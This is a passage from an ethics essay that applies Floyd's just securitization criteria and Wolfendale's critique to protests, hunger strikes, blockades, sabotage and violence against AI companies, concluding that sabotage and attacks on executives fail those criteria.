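Wolfendale worries most about the chance-of-success test. The civil rights movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 partly through civil disobedience and some armed resistance, but the Supreme Court and state legislatures have since weakened the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If success means ending the threat, similar tactics would probably fail again, especially if the state responded with violence. An oppressed group would then have to choose between ineffective ordinary politics and doing nothing.

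Her best example is the armed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. None had a reasonable chance of success, so she thinks Floyd's theory condemns them, although people now regard them as heroic. She proposes relaxing or dropping this requirement for groups that resist an unjust state. States would still have to meet it, because futile emergency measures do far more harm when a state takes them.

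Floyd replies that Wolfendale has misread the test, which only compares emergency measures with less harmful options. A rebellion with a 1 per cent chance of success passes the test if petitions have no chance.

Floyd is right about her own criterion, but the same difficulty arises under macro-proportionality. Suppose that an uprising has a 1 per cent chance of freeing 1,000 people, and that the authorities will probably execute 50 rebels. On average, it frees ten people and leads to about 50 deaths. Wolfendale suggests counting the affirmation of human dignity as a good. Floyd makes a similar suggestion, citing the philosopher Daniel Statman's view that victims who resist against hopeless odds reaffirm their honour and so partly succeed. However, Floyd counts only the good named in the just cause, which is protection from the threat, so honour would not count.

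A simpler explanation is that the rebels mainly risked their own lives and fought the people who enslaved them. Harm that volunteers accept, or that people bring on themselves by enslaving others, should probably count for less than harm to bystanders. Floyd would have to change her theory to allow this, since she counts all harm. The change would help justify a hunger strike, but not a hopeless attack on an AI company that injured a cleaner.

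### Has the state failed?

Wolfendale's argument depends on the state being part of the threat and on ordinary politics having failed for generations. Campaigners against AI in the United States are in a much better position because they can vote and lobby, and the Sanders–Casar bill is before Congress. The bill is unlikely to pass, but a government has not failed just because it is slow. Floyd allows it time to find out whether ordinary measures work, and METR's October review of Anthropic's models suggests there is probably some time left for legislation, though nobody knows how much.

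Climate campaigners have a stronger case, because the evidence is better and governments have had decades to act. Yet Britain's emissions had roughly halved since 1990 by the time its government approved the Rosebank oilfield in 2023. Britain's climate policy may have been too slow, but it had not failed completely.

A group also needs evidence that people outside it could accept. AI campaigners can cite the companies themselves. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Stop AI organizer Wynd Kaufmyn pointed to a remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement and urged an industry-wide pause, according to Fortune (2026). These statements are good evidence of a serious risk, but they do not support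 a Stop AI member's claim, quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, that the group faces "an imminent threat to our lives".

### Hunger strikes and blockades

Lawful protest is ordinary politics and needs no just cause. In 2026, for example, nearly 200 people marched on Anthropic's headquarters, according to Futurism.

Hunger strikes are less typical because they can kill the striker. Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office on 1 September 2025, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories (San Francisco Standard, 2025). Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was starting to shut down, and by then Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had not responded.

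Another striker, Elliot Callender, began fasting outside Anthropic in November 2026. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he wants the company to stop developing AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. These strikes are still best classed as ordinary politics, since the strikers broke no law by fasting and accepted the physical harm to themselves.

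Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes that AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest. This does not necessarily mean that they doubt their own warnings. Someone can think extinction likely and still reject drastic measures because they expect those measures to be ineffective.

Blockades break the law without violence. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains. A jury later convicted one of the protesters, Kaufmyn, of trespassing and three other offences. She is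 believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives her sentence as seven days, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives it as 14.

Floyd lists civil disobedience as a form of securitization, but locking an office door for a few hours hardly counts as an extraordinary measure if the people inside can leave safely. The same is true of the two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, which ended when police removed 13 students (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Such protests may still be wrong for other reasons.

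If a blockade counts as one, the hardest test is chance of success. A blockade cannot physically stop AI development. The one at OpenAI took place on a Saturday, so it probably interrupted little work. A blockade could succeed only by winning support, and it would have to win more than a lawful protest on the pavement would. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference when Kaufmyn's trial began, but her jailing attracted reporters from several countries. Lawbreaking seems to have won the group more attention, but nobody has shown that it persuaded more people.

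### Damage to property

In October 2023 two supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil sprayed water-based orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library in Oxford, to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that the judge ruled out a defence of proportionality and gave them suspended sentences.

American courts were harsher to two activists who threw red powder on the US Constitution's display case, sentencing one to 18 months in prison and the other to two years. The Art Newspaper (2024) quotes the judge calling their actions "unserious, ineffective and unconnected to the climate". Her last two criticisms closely match Floyd's tests of success and targeting. The activists wanted President Joe Biden to declare a climate emergency, which E&E News notes he never did.

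In November 2026 a jury cleared five activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters in London, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026). An acquittal does not show that an action was morally justified, since a jury decides only whether prosecutors have proved a crime.

Sabotage can pass the targeting test if it damages the source of the danger, and it sometimes works. In 2011 Japan ended its Antarctic whale hunt early, citing Sea Shepherd's harassment. But AI development is harder to obstruct than a small whaling fleet because it is spread across many companies and countries. If saboteurs destroyed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take about 101. The company would then improve its security, and the public might turn against the cause.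 A law could stop every company in the country, so trying to persuade legislators is the better option even if the chance of success is small.

### Violence against people

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man from Texas and later looked for a possible accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). New details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), so it is unclear how far the attack was political.

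Such an attack would be unjustified whatever the motive. Wolfendale quotes Floyd's rule that killing someone who negligently fails to prevent a threat is permissible only if it is "causally effective in preventing that threat". Killing the head of an AI company would not prevent the threat, because colleagues and competitors would continue the work. It would also make legislators less willing to listen to campaigners, so it would be less likely to succeed than persuasion. The attack would violate the victim's right to life and endanger family members, guards and neighbours.

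This argument holds even for someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, because they still have no reason to believe that murder would prevent it. The case would be different if one person were about to release a deadly virus and force were the only way to stop them. No one person is in that position in AI development, because thousands of people are working on it.

### Self-appointed protectors of humanity

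Critics could object that without an authority criterion, the theory encourages anyone with an apocalyptic belief to take emergency powers. Floyd's tests of just referent object and right intention guard against actors who serve themselves. They don't guard against fanatics who sincerely want to protect humanity, and people who risk prison for that purpose are probably sincere.

The risk of unjustified sabotage grows with the number of groups considering it. If 100 groups independently consider sabotage, and each has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In a legislature, a majority would have to make the mistake. Loose movements also have little control over their members. Stop AI's protests have been non-violent, but Gazetteer SF reports that one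 member vanished after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI.

The best reply is that an authority criterion would wrongly rule out the clearest cases of justified resistance, such as resistance by enslaved people, where only the slaveholding states had legal authority. Floyd's condition of state failure handles these cases better because it permits resistance to a state that oppresses people, but not to one that is still responding to a danger by ordinary means.

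This reply leaves each group to judge for itself whether the state has failed. The traditional remedy in civil disobedience is to act openly and accept the legal consequences, as Kaufmyn said she would. She also planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California, the defence requires an emergency, no adequate legal alternative and a belief that a reasonable person would share, conditions similar to Floyd's criteria. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law.

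Courts can refuse to hear such arguments, so this check is imperfect, but secret saboteurs try to avoid it altogether. Floyd could therefore require private groups to act openly wherever they can expect a fair trial. That rule would not condemn enslaved rebels, because they could not expect one.

### Verdicts on action against AI companies

No published work appears to apply Floyd's criteria to private action against AI companies, so these verdicts are neither hers nor Wolfendale's. They concern the United States in December 2026 and assume for the sake of argument that a blockade is an emergency measure.

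| Criterion | Blockade of an office | Secret sabotage of a data centre | Attack on an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State failure (Floyd's condition for private groups) | Not yet met, because ordinary politics may still work | Not yet met, because ordinary politics may still work | Not yet met, because ordinary politics may still work |
| Just reason | Met if a probability of a few per cent is enough | Depends on evidence that this project is close to dangerous superintelligence | Depends on evidence that the company is close to dangerous superintelligence |
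| Just referent object | Met | Met | Met |
| Right intention | Met if the protesters act openly to prevent a catastrophe | Depends on the saboteurs' motives | Depends on the attacker's motives |
| Macro-proportionality | Depends on whether it wins enough support to outweigh the disruption | Not met, because it would gain very little time | Not met, because it would cause grave harm and leave the danger in place |
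| Chance of success | Depends on whether it persuades more people than lawful protest | Not met, because persuading legislators is more promising | Not met, because other people would continue the work |
| Targeted measures | Met | Depends on whether the data centre has other users | Not met, because it endangers family and neighbours |
| Least harm | Depends on whether a protest on the pavement would work as well | Not met, because lawful campaigning is less harmful | Not met, because lawful campaigning is less harmful |
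| Respect for human rights | Met if people can leave the building safely | Depends on whether the sabotage could injure anyone | Not met |
| Timely end | Depends on whether the protesters leave once the blockade stops being justified | Not met unless the saboteurs stop immediately | Not met unless the attacker stops immediately |
| Return to ordinary politics | Depends on whether the group goes back to lawful protest | Depends on whether the group publicly gives up sabotage | Depends on whether the attacker publicly gives up violence |
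| Restorative measures | Depends on whether the group pays for any damage | Depends on whether the group compensates the owner and other users | Depends on whether the attacker compensates the victims |
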